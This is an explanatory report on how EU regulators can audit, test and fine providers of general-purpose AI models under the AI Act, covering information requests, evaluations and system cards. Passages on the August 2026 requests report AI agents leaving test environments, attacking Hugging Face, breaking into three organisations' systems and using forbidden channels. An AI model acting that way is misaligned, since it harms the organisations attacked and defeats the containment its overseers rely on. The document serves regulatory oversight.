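# Auditing non-European AI models: what European regulators can demand, test and verify

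## What an AI audit is and who would be audited

In an AI audit, someone outside the company that built a model checks the company's claims or conduct against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion others can rely on. In the European Union, these checks take place under the AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to keep records about them. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can perform many distinct tasks and go into many products. Companies that offer the most capable models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Most models used in Europe come from the United States or China, so much of what an auditor would want to examine is outside the EU.

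Suppose a Californian company releases a model and states publicly that the model keeps to the limits its operators set. An official at the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, wants to know whether the statement is true. Something close to this happened in August 2026, when the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while the legal publisher Mondaq gives 29 August. By Mondaq's account, one set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations of models and monitoring after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) links the Commission's requests to incidents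 in which AI agents, some running on OpenAI's models, used websites and communication channels that internal rules forbade.

A reply to such a request is a second statement by the same company. The company has reason to answer carefully, because a misleading reply can bring a fine, but the official cannot tell from the reply alone how the model behaves. The Commission apparently sees this problem. etailment reports that it does not want to rely on providers' accounts alone and is preparing its own secure test environments.

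### The five parts of an audit

A widely used definition from the International Organization for Standardization describes an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented" process in which someone gathers objective evidence and judges how far it meets a set of criteria (ISO, 2026). An audit therefore involves an auditor, an audited party, criteria, evidence and a conclusion.

In the official's case, the audited party is the Californian company, and the auditors are either her own colleagues or experts whom the Commission appoints. The criteria are the requirements against which the auditors compare the evidence. ISO accepts laws, contracts, industry standards and an organisation's own policies as criteria, so they could be an article of the AI Act or the company's own published rule about when it will release a model. Evidence means records, statements and other information that is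 relevant to the criteria and that the auditors can verify, such as the logs of the company's test runs or the results of repeating the tests. Each comparison produces a finding, which is either compliance or non-compliance when the criteria are legal. The auditors consider the findings together to reach a conclusion.

Of the things an audit needs, criteria are the most likely to be missing from AI companies' statements. An auditor cannot check the claim "our model is safe" as it stands. An auditor can check whether the model left its test environment in none of 500 runs under described conditions, and whether the company followed its own policy when a run went wrong. Much of the work of an AI audit therefore comes before any testing, when the auditor turns general assurances into claims specific enough to be proven false.

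ISO wrote its standard for management systems, the rules and routines by which an organisation runs itself, but allows other uses if the auditors are competent to carry them out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give a definition more specific to AI in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Under their definition, auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, and both tasks require deep access to non-public information. They also want auditors to look at the whole company, because harm can come from its security or decision-making as well as from the model.

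Four other activities resemble audits and often supply them with material.

A model evaluation measures what a model can do or does do. Say testers put 200 requests for help with a cyberattack to the model, and it complies with six. Whether six is too many depends on a criterion, and whether the company told the truth depends on what it had claimed. The AI Act gives evaluations a similar supporting role. Under *Article 92*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model to assess its provider's compliance when the information it has gathered does not suffice, or to investigate large-scale risks. (Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any analysis of a model or of the organisation that operates it.)

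An inspection is a direct look at a place, a thing or a set of records. Inspectors may visit an office and interview staff to gather evidence, but they need not judge the company as a whole.

A certifier attests that a product or an organisation meets a standard, usually after an audit, so that buyers need not check for themselves. Few standards yet exist for certifying general-purpose models. The Act uses the term "conformity assessment" only for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers or lenders use to judge people. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission had not yet asked the European standards bodies for standards on general-purpose models.

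Academic researchers choose their own questions and are not obliged to give anyone a verdict. They may show that a class of models shares a weakness without checking whether any company had denied it. Outsiders also work mostly with public products and documents. Brundage and colleagues consider such work valuable but insufficient, since it rarely reveals the exact conditions of a company's own tests or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

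### Who checks, and on whose behalf

Auditors also classify audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, an organisation checks itself or has someone do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, the auditor has an interest in the organisation, usually as a customer. For example, a European bank that builds an assistant on the Californian model might send its security staff to question the company. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an independent auditing organisation or a public authority. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) lists certification audits and statutory and regulatory audits as third-party audits, so the AI Office acts as a third party when it checks whether a company complies with the Act.

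ISO calls an audit "independent" but also allows first-party audits. *Audit*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA), explains the minimum requirement for independence, which is that auditors are not responsible for what they examine. A company's internal audit department can meet that requirement. Its opinion is useful to the board, but outsiders, including officials in Brussels, have little reason to rely on it.

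A system card is the public report that a developer issues with a model to describe its tests, results and safeguards. If a laboratory pays a consultant to check its own system card and then announces that outside experts have reviewed it, it is harder to say whether this is an audit.

There is a case for calling the consultant's review an audit. The consultant is an outsider, the laboratory has supplied evidence, and the criterion can be as simple as whether each sentence in the card is accurate. The laboratory's fee does not rule it out, since companies also pay the auditors of their financial accounts. But if the consultant works on the laboratory's behalf, ISO's definition makes the review a first-party check, however able the consultant. The review's conclusion is also a weak point. Brundage and colleagues report that developers typically grant non-public access through individual contracts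 whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. If the laboratory chose which chapters to submit and could have withheld an unfavourable report, readers cannot know how much weight to give a favourable one.

So the usual version of this arrangement is a first-party check with outside help. It would come much closer to an audit if the consultant set the scope, worked to written criteria, could demand records that the laboratory had not offered, and published a conclusion that the laboratory could neither edit nor suppress. (How far money and past employment compromise an auditor is a further question.)

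Brundage and colleagues would draw the line less sharply. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the top level they could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level one and concede that levels three and four are not yet feasible. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI models, so they know these arrangements first-hand but also have an interest in seeing the market grow. Still, a scale suits the official rather well, because she can treat the consultant's report as evidence, ask for the contract and the unedited findings, and then decide how much remains to be checked. Outside testing can find real faults. The paper notes that the British and American government institutes for AI security and standards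 identified safety issues before release, which developers then addressed. But those institutes are public bodies, so their record is weak evidence about consultants whom a laboratory hires.

### Models, systems and platforms

The AI Act sets different duties for AI models and AI systems, so an auditor has to know which one she is examining. A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. A system is a model together with whatever lets people or machines use it. *Recital 97* calls for a clear separation between the two for legal certainty, and European Commission guidance treats an interface as a component of a system. A typical AI agent is therefore a system with a general-purpose model inside it.

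*Article 3*, as the European Commission publishes it, defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for payment or free of charge. A Chinese company that supplies a model to European users for free can thus be a provider, as can an American one that charges by the word. A downstream provider, such as the bank with its assistant, integrates its own or another company's model into a system. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that duties may apply at both levels, and that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only under certain conditions.

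The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would also cover internal use, and so would reach further than this definition.

People use "AI platform" to mean a model, a product that runs on the model, or a large online platform that contains the product. For example, Grok is the name of both the American company xAI's models and a chatbot that runs on them, and the chatbot is available inside the social network X. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission opened a formal investigation in January 2026 after manipulated sexually explicit images appeared on X. It investigated X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A question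 about how xAI assessed the risks of the model itself would go to xAI under the AI Act.

Supervision is divided similarly, with the AI Office supervising models. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment of July 2026 also gave it sole responsibility for AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, and for certain systems built on general-purpose models. According to Mondaq, the latter are those made by the model's own provider or a company in the same group. National authorities supervise the rest. The bank would answer to a national authority for its assistant, and the Californian company would answer to the AI Office for the underlying model.

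An audit result for one object does not carry over to another. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request because its maker added a filter, while another company's product built on the same model may have no such filter. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to test one component and draw conclusions about the whole.

### The compute threshold and the Code of Practice

All providers of general-purpose models have documentation and copyright duties. Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act defines as risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that depend on the model. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the legislators added a shortcut. Under *Article 51*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy, a model is presumed to have such capabilities once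 its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. A computer performing a billion billion of these operations per second would take about 116 days to reach that threshold.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It can also change the threshold, which was still 10^25 in September 2026. Training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. The provider knows the figure, but outsiders mostly have to estimate it. Brundage and colleagues use a training compute figure as their example when they explain what they mean by verification. An auditor may have to check a model's training compute before anyone can say which duties apply.

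The Act states these duties in general terms. Independent experts wrote more detailed commitments into a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three chapters. Those on Transparency and Copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the chapter on Safety and Security is for the few whose models carry systemic risk. Kroet (2025) reported 26 companies among the first signatories on 1 August 2025. The Commission's list of September 2026 is shorter:

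| Chapters signed | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Whole Code: better-known developers | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| Whole Code: other companies | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |
| Safety and Security only | xAI |

Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the code of practice. They have the same legal duties as signatories but must show compliance by other means, as xAI must for transparency and copyright. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told non-signatories to expect more requests for information.

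An auditor uses the Code mainly as a source of criteria. She can hold Anthropic or Google to the commitments they signed, but for Meta or DeepSeek she must start from the Act's general wording and whatever method the company offers in place of the Code. Even a signatory that keeps every commitment has no automatic legal protection. European Parliament Research points out that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity, and none exist for general-purpose models.

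### The timetable

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year the AI Office could only engage with companies informally. Its powers to demand information, obtain access to models, require changes and impose fines began on 2 August 2026. The amendment of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the duties on general-purpose models.

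*Article 111*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy, gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models into compliance if they placed them on the market before 2 August 2025. The official in Brussels therefore first needs the model's release date. She can hold the Californian company to the Act's duties now if it first offered its model in the EU in the summer of 2026, but if the model dates from the spring of 2025, the company can answer that it has until August 2027.

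## The Commission's powers to demand information, access and changes

Suppose the Californian company first offered its model in the EU in the summer of 2026, so that the official in Brussels can act at once. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can request documents, test the model, and require the company to change the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the company for failing to cooperate with any of these steps or for breaking the Act's other rules. The Act says the Commission "may" use these powers, so the Commission decides whether and when to use them.

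Before August 2026 the AI Office depended on companies' goodwill. Anthropic, for instance, offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. Pisonero Hernández reported the offer for the news agency Agence Europe and quoted Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. She said that from August companies would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models.

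### Requests for information

A case will usually begin with a letter requesting information from the provider. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may request the documentation that the Act obliges the provider to keep, and anything else needed to assess whether the provider complies. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue", a formal round of talks with the provider, but need not. The letter must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider must reply. Its lawyers may do so on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

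The Act sets no standard deadline for replies. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which fills in the Act's procedure, lets a provider ask for more time if it gives reasons before its deadline passes. The Commission then considers whether a delay would harm the investigation. Replies go to the Commission digitally, with a certified electronic signature. If a file is unusable, the Commission treats it as never received, but must tell the sender and allow time for a correction.

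The letter has to specify what the Commission wants, so the official needs some idea of what the company holds. She can ask for the logs of every run in which the model left its test environment, but only if she thinks such logs might exist. If she asks a vague question, the company can give a vague answer and claim to have complied. Tips from people who know more than she does are therefore valuable, and the AI Office has several ways to receive them.

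The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has launched a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a separate channel for downstream providers. An engineer at the Californian company could use the whistleblower tool to tell the official which logs to request. Downstream providers, such as the bank that built its assistant on the company's model, have a right to complain under Article 89(2) of the Act. According to Mondaq, they can allege failings in a model's technical documentation, in the information they receive as customers, in the provider's copyright policy or in its handling of systemic risk. A complaint alone is not proof, but it can supply the facts for a first request. If the Commission opens fining proceedings because of the bank's complaint and later wants to drop them, it must first let the bank give its views.

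The AI Office can also receive warnings from the scientific panel, for which the European Commission recruited 60 independent experts. *Article 90*, in the European Commission's text, lets the panel send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51. The second ground is useful if the provider has not disclosed how much computing power it used. The alert must name a contact at the provider and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. It needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an unofficial copy of the panel's rules.

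After an alert, the Commission may use any of its powers over models once it has informed the AI Board, in which member states have representatives. It may also decide to do nothing. The panel has no power to request information from companies itself, but it can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work.

### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining these powers. It is more likely to have sent them on 24 August, the date Mätzler gives, than on 29 August, the date Mondaq gives. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he is close to the companies that received the letters. 29 August was a Saturday, when official letters are unlikely to be sent. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen. According to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des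 informations*, she published it on the weekend before Tuesday 1 September, when the Commission confirmed the requests to the press.

Accounts also differ on how many companies received questions. Mondaq reports that more than 30 received the questions on copyright and training data alone. But MLex, a regulatory news service, quotes a Commission spokesman who gave "more than 30" as the total for all subjects. Virkkunen's figures in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* fit his. She says that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data. Mondaq probably mistook the total for the number of companies asked about copyright and training data.

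The Commission has not published the list of recipients. Virkkunen confirmed that it includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies, and the spokesman said the recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia.

The two groups received letters for different reasons. The safety questions followed incidents over the summer. In July an agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. On security, the AI Office asked how the developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats. According to Virkkunen, the Commission also sent guidance on how to carry out an outside evaluation, along with its questions on the subject. That guidance may matter as much as the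 questions, since an auditor could later use it as a criterion.

The companies that received the copyright questions had not published summaries of their training data and, according to Mondaq, had stayed out of the AI Office's informal talks on compliance. The AI Office asked them to supply the summary and explain how they follow EU copyright law. Their refusal to engage during the voluntary year seems to have been a reason for the formal questions. This fits the Commission's warning that companies outside the Code of Practice should expect more requests, although nobody has published how many recipients had signed it.

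Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, which was added in 2026 and covers AI systems, a company may decline to answer a "simple request". Article 91, which covers models, has no such category and obliges the provider to reply. A company that ignored the letter because of its title would therefore be taking a considerable risk. It might argue in court that the Commission had misled it, but Mondaq describes requests to model providers as legally binding, and the text of Article 91 supports that view.

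On 11 October 2026 the Commission was reviewing the companies' replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which points out that a request does not establish an infringement. Reports up to that date mention no evaluation under Article 92, no corrective measure and no fine. This may have changed by December. Article 92 does not require the Commission to announce that it has asked for access to a model, so an evaluation could begin without the public knowing.

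A slow start to enforcement would not be unusual. Christoph compares the AI Office's position with the Commission's early enforcement of the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of that law's first duties taking effect in August 2023, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these early cases produced a fine in the first year. Christoph also notes that the team handling them was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience with competition cases.

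### Testing the model

If the Californian company answers every question on time and states that the model has never left its test environment, the official may still want to test the model herself.

Article 92 gives the AI Office two possible grounds for evaluating a model. The first, insufficient information about compliance, covers any general-purpose model but applies only after the AI Office has requested information under Article 91. The second, the investigation of large-scale risks, covers only models with systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert from the panel. This wording makes an alert typical but not required, and the second ground doesn't require an earlier request for information either. After an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, the AI Office could therefore go straight to testing.

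Article 92 does not define "insufficient", so a company could argue that its information was complete because it had answered every question, and that the AI Office therefore had no ground to test. The better reading is probably that information is insufficient whenever it does not allow the AI Office to judge compliance, however complete the reply looks. Otherwise a company could block an evaluation simply by sending enough documents. A court may have to decide the point. Until then, the AI Office has a stronger legal basis for evaluating a model that carries systemic risk, because it can use both triggers.

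The AI Office must consult the AI Board before an evaluation on either ground. The Board gives an opinion but cannot veto the evaluation. The Commission may then appoint independent experts to do the testing and request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. It must give reasons for the request and set a deadline. Here too, the AI Office can first hold a structured dialogue to ask about the company's internal testing and safeguards. A sensible official would probably use it to find out what to test.

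### Changes, commitments and withdrawal

If a model tests badly, the Commission can require its provider to act. *Article 93*, in the European Commission's text, lets the Commission request three kinds of measure where "necessary and appropriate". It can require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the duty of foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU. It can also require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these measures requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined.

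The conditions for these measures differ. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. Documents alone are not enough, even if they are the provider's own and describe the danger plainly. The text sets no such condition for restricting or withdrawing a model. On a literal reading, the Commission would need an evaluation to make a provider add a filter, but not to take the model off the market. A provider would surely object that withdrawal without testing is disproportionate, and the words "necessary and appropriate" give that objection some support.

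The list also has a gap, because the power to order compliance does not mention Article 55. That article contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk, including the duty to assess and reduce that risk. If the Californian company has assessed its risks carelessly, the Commission can fine it for breaking Article 55. But to make the company reduce the risk, which is one of the Commission's main remedies, it would ordinarily have to evaluate the model first.

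The AI Office may again hold a structured dialogue before requesting a measure. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. Christoph likens this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle a case by promising to change their behaviour, without a finding that they broke the law. He thinks the mechanism could be powerful but warns that companies would take vague promises as a sign that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation.

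A precise commitment in such a settlement gives an auditor a much better criterion than the Act's general wording. For example, a company might promise that no agent will run with internet access until an outside team has tested its confinement. But if the case ends with the settlement, nobody has established whether the company's original statement about its model was true.

### Fines

Under *Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, the Commission may fine a provider that, intentionally or negligently, breaks the Act's rules, ignores a request for information or answers it incorrectly, fails to carry out a measure under Article 93, or refuses access to a model for an evaluation. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher.

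The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. A hypothetical provider with a turnover of EUR 40 billion could therefore be fined up to EUR 1.2 billion. For one with a turnover of EUR 100 million, 3% is only EUR 3 million, so the cap is EUR 15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The percentage sets the cap for providers with a turnover above EUR 500 million.

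These are maximums. The Commission must keep the fine proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as any commitments the provider made, including those in the Code of Practice. A small company that sent one careless reply would be unlikely to pay close to EUR 15 million.

Christoph gives a lower maximum fine of 1% of turnover or EUR 7.5 million for companies that refuse information or access, but Article 101 applies the same cap to these refusals as to every other offence it covers. For the larger invented provider, the difference is EUR 800 million. The lower figures appear in Article 99(5), which Mondaq describes as covering misleading information given to national authorities and certifying bodies. Christoph may have taken them from there.

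Even the higher cap might not persuade every company to open its model. A company that expects testers to find something that would force it to withdraw a profitable product may prefer to pay the fine, and the Commission would still know nothing more about the model. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", the daily charges that authorities use to press companies to comply, but the sentence that grants the power to penalise companies covers only fines.

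### How a fining case runs

The implementing regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, two weeks before the first requests. The Commission can ask for documents, test a model and request measures without opening formal proceedings. It can wait to open them until it is considering a fine.

The Commission may order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

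The power to impose interim measures is a strong one for a procedural regulation. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions such measures, and Article 101 authorises the Commission only to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fining cases. A provider whose model the Commission had blocked might well ask the EU's Court of Justice whether that authority covers interim measures.

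In an ordinary case the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to answer in writing. The answer can run to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. It must be in an official EU language, and a Chinese developer that submits internal documents in Chinese must attach a faithful translation. The Commission may disregard anything that arrives late.

The provider can see the Commission's evidence only after it has received the preliminary findings. It then gets every document that the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can usually see the whole file unredacted, but they may not share its contents with the company, and the Commission must know their names in advance. The internal papers of the Commission, the AI Board and the scientific panel stay closed.

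The provider's outside experts may read evidence about its model that others give the Commission, such as a university laboratory's report of a fault. The regulation treats a laboratory that supplied evidence voluntarily as having agreed to this. The laboratory can mark passages as confidential, and should do so promptly, because the Commission may otherwise assume that they contain no secrets. If the Commission still wants to disclose a marked passage, the laboratory has a week to object. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside experts, if the harm from disclosure would outweigh the provider's need for the document in its defence.

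The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose a fine, or five years from its end if the infringement continued. A request for information, a request for access, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts the five-year period. If the Californian company sent a misleading reply on 1 October 2026, the Commission could fine it until October 2031. A request for access to the model in March 2030 would extend that deadline to March 2035. The outer limit is ten years, here October 2036, plus any time the case spends before the Court of Justice. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and that period can also restart.

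The Commission can reopen a closed case, for instance if the provider breaks a binding commitment, if the Commission closed the case based on misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly. The provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Products and platforms

Everything so far concerns the model. If the Californian company also runs a chatbot on that model, the chatbot is an AI system, and the AI Office has different powers over it. These powers come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amendment.

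The AI Office has sole responsibility for AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, but *Article 75*, in the European Commission's text, makes some exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for AI systems in regulated products such as medical devices, systems for critical infrastructure and the courts, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

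A national inspector investigating how an AI system judges loan applications may need information about the underlying model that its developer won't give her. If the system is high-risk and she has made every appropriate effort to get the information, she can ask the AI Office to obtain it. Within 30 days, the Office must give her whatever it considers relevant. If she suspects a problem with a product that only the AI Office may supervise, she can ask the Office to investigate. It then has four months to tell her whether it will and, if not, why.

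The AI Office can send inspectors to check the products it supervises, a power that Articles 90 to 93 do not provide for models. Under Article 75a, its officials may enter a company's premises, examine and copy records on any medium, question staff, and seal rooms and files. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help and can call in the police. In some countries, a judge must approve the visit first. The AI Office can also order a company to explain its system, give access to it and keep relevant data. The right of entry covers only premises in the EU, which is a serious limit when the engineers and servers are in California.

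*Article 75c* adds daily penalties, which the rules on models lack. These can reach 5% of average daily turnover, or about EUR 5.5 million a day for the provider with annual turnover of EUR 40 billion. But the maximum penalty for misleading replies is lower than under the rules on models.

| | General-purpose models | AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company answer a request? | Yes | Only if the AI Office makes it by formal decision |
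| Can officials enter premises? | Articles 90 to 93 give no such power | Yes, within the EU |
| Maximum fine for a misleading reply | 3% of turnover or EUR 15 million | 1% of turnover or EUR 7.5 million |
| Daily penalties for refusing to cooperate | Article 101 grants no clear power | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

The official may therefore find it easier to investigate the chatbot than the model inside it. Inspectors visiting the company's Dublin office about the chatbot could come across test reports on the model. Article 75a restricts such material to the purposes of the AI Act, which include the rules on models, so the official could probably use the reports in a case about the model as well. The company would no doubt dispute this if the visit looked like a pretext for investigating the model.

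The Digital Services Act gives the Commission further powers over online platforms and search engines that it has designated as very large because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its Article 69 allows officials to inspect a platform's premises and demand explanations of its algorithms and data handling. Under Article 72, the Commission can monitor a platform continuously, order access to its databases and algorithms, and appoint outside experts and auditors to help. Fines can reach 6% of turnover, twice the AI Act's cap for models. The law concerns the service and the harm it spreads, so the Commission can make its case without establishing how a developer trained or tested a model.

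The Commission took this route in January 2026 with its investigation of X over Grok, and Help Net Security's August account of the case mentions no outcome. The AI Act offers a second route from 2 December 2026, when its ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent takes effect. The AI Office can enforce that ban against Grok because xAI makes both the chatbot and the model, and because the chatbot is part of a very large platform.

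ChatGPT comes under the AI Office for the first of those reasons alone, because OpenAI makes both the product and the models. The AI Office can therefore inspect OpenAI's European premises over ChatGPT whether or not the Commission designates the service as a very large platform or search engine. The Commission would need that designation to use the inspection and monitoring powers of the Digital Services Act, which carry higher fines.

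## How system cards, technical documentation and training-data summaries differ from ethics reports

Before demanding anything new from the Californian company, the official in Brussels can read what it has already written about its model. The company may have published an ethics report, a system card and a summary of its training data. It should also hold technical documentation for the AI Office and a shorter set of information for businesses that build on the model. These documents overlap, but they have different readers, and errors in them have different consequences for the company.

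An ethics report, often called a responsible-AI report, describes how a company intends to develop and use AI in general. It usually covers the company's principles, its internal committees, staff training and a few projects that went well. A system card covers a single model or a small family of models. The AI Act requires neither document by name.

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, inform the companies that build on it, and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk, but they must still publish the training-data summary.

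| Document | Who writes it | Who may read it | What it describes | Can anyone check its claims? | What follows in the EU if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics or responsible-AI report | The company | Anyone | Principles, committees, selected projects | Rarely, because few sentences name a model, a test or a date | Nothing specific under the AI Act; general law on misleading advertising may apply |
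| System card | The model's developer | Anyone | One model's tests, results and safeguards | Partly, if the developer gives the test conditions | No fine for the card itself; a possible fine if the company repeats the error to the AI Office |
| Technical documentation | The provider | The AI Office on request, and national authorities through it | Design, training, data, computing power | Yes, if officials can compare it with internal records | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or EUR 15 million |
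| Information for downstream providers | The provider | Companies that build on the model | Uses, limits, inputs and outputs, licence | Partly, by using the model | The same fine; a downstream provider can also complain to the AI Office |
| Training-data summary | The provider | Anyone | Where the training data came from | Partly, where it names datasets or websites | The same fine |

The official can formally ask the company to confirm the system card's main results in writing (see the row on system cards). The company can then be fined if those results are wrong.

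### Specific enough to be false

A claim is checkable if it is specific enough for someone to find it false. That depends more on its wording than on the kind of document it appears in.

Microsoft publishes a "Data Summary" with its Phi-4 model. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, report that where the summary should state whether Microsoft trained the model on public data, the company wrote "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". That sentence would suit any ethics report. Any breach of a privacy law would strictly make it false, but Microsoft could dismiss the breach as an exception, and the sentence gives an auditor no particular law, dataset or period to start from. A plain "yes" would have been more useful because someone could have proved it wrong.

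A better example is the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, which in 2024 disclosed training compute of 6.00 × 10^23 floating-point operations and energy use of 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). An auditor could check both figures against hardware logs and electricity bills. The compute figure also matters legally because it is about 6% of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

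Results in a system card tend to fall between these two examples. If the Californian company's card reports no escapes from the test environment in 500 runs, a single escape in the company's own logs of those runs would prove the claim false. But an auditor who wants to repeat the test needs to know which version of the model the company used, what tools and instructions the model had, and what counted as an escape. If the card lacks these details and she gets a different result, the company can reply that she ran a different test.

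A claim can also be verifiable but useless for auditing a model. If a company writes in its ethics report that 4,000 employees have completed a course on responsible AI, an auditor can count the certificates, but she will learn nothing about the model from them.

### What developers leave out of their cards

System cards developed from model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019. According to *Knowledge Cards* (2026), a model card was meant to describe a model's intended use, its performance for different groups of people and its known limitations, so that others could decide responsibly whether to adopt it. Researchers later proposed similar cards for datasets, and developers extended the idea to the risks of whole systems.

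Many developers never adopted model cards. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a study of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, in which only 44.2% of the models had one. Existing cards tend to cover engineering better than safety. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 of them and found that more than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. Developers often mentioned safety tests, bias and limitations but rarely described them in depth. More than 80% of the cards had nothing on interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its outputs.

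Those 100 cards are a poor guide to the much longer ones that OpenAI or Anthropic publishes with a flagship model. But long cards have gaps too. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), most system cards concentrate on the model and leave out the software around it. They lack information on who can log in, how the system isolates its parts, how long the operator keeps logs and how many requests a user may send. The official would need this information to investigate an escape from a test environment, because an escape depends on the environment's security as well as on the model. The paper also recommends that developers keep their cards up to date and record the faults they have fixed in each release, as software makers do.

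*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) covers models whose weights anyone can download. Their developers frequently warn that a model "may generate harmful content" but do not describe how they tested it, what went wrong or which attacks weaken its safeguards. An auditor could not disprove such a warning. The study also found that the depth of a model's documentation depended on who had developed it and hardly at all on its popularity, which explained less than 1% of the variation. User demand therefore apparently does little to improve documentation.

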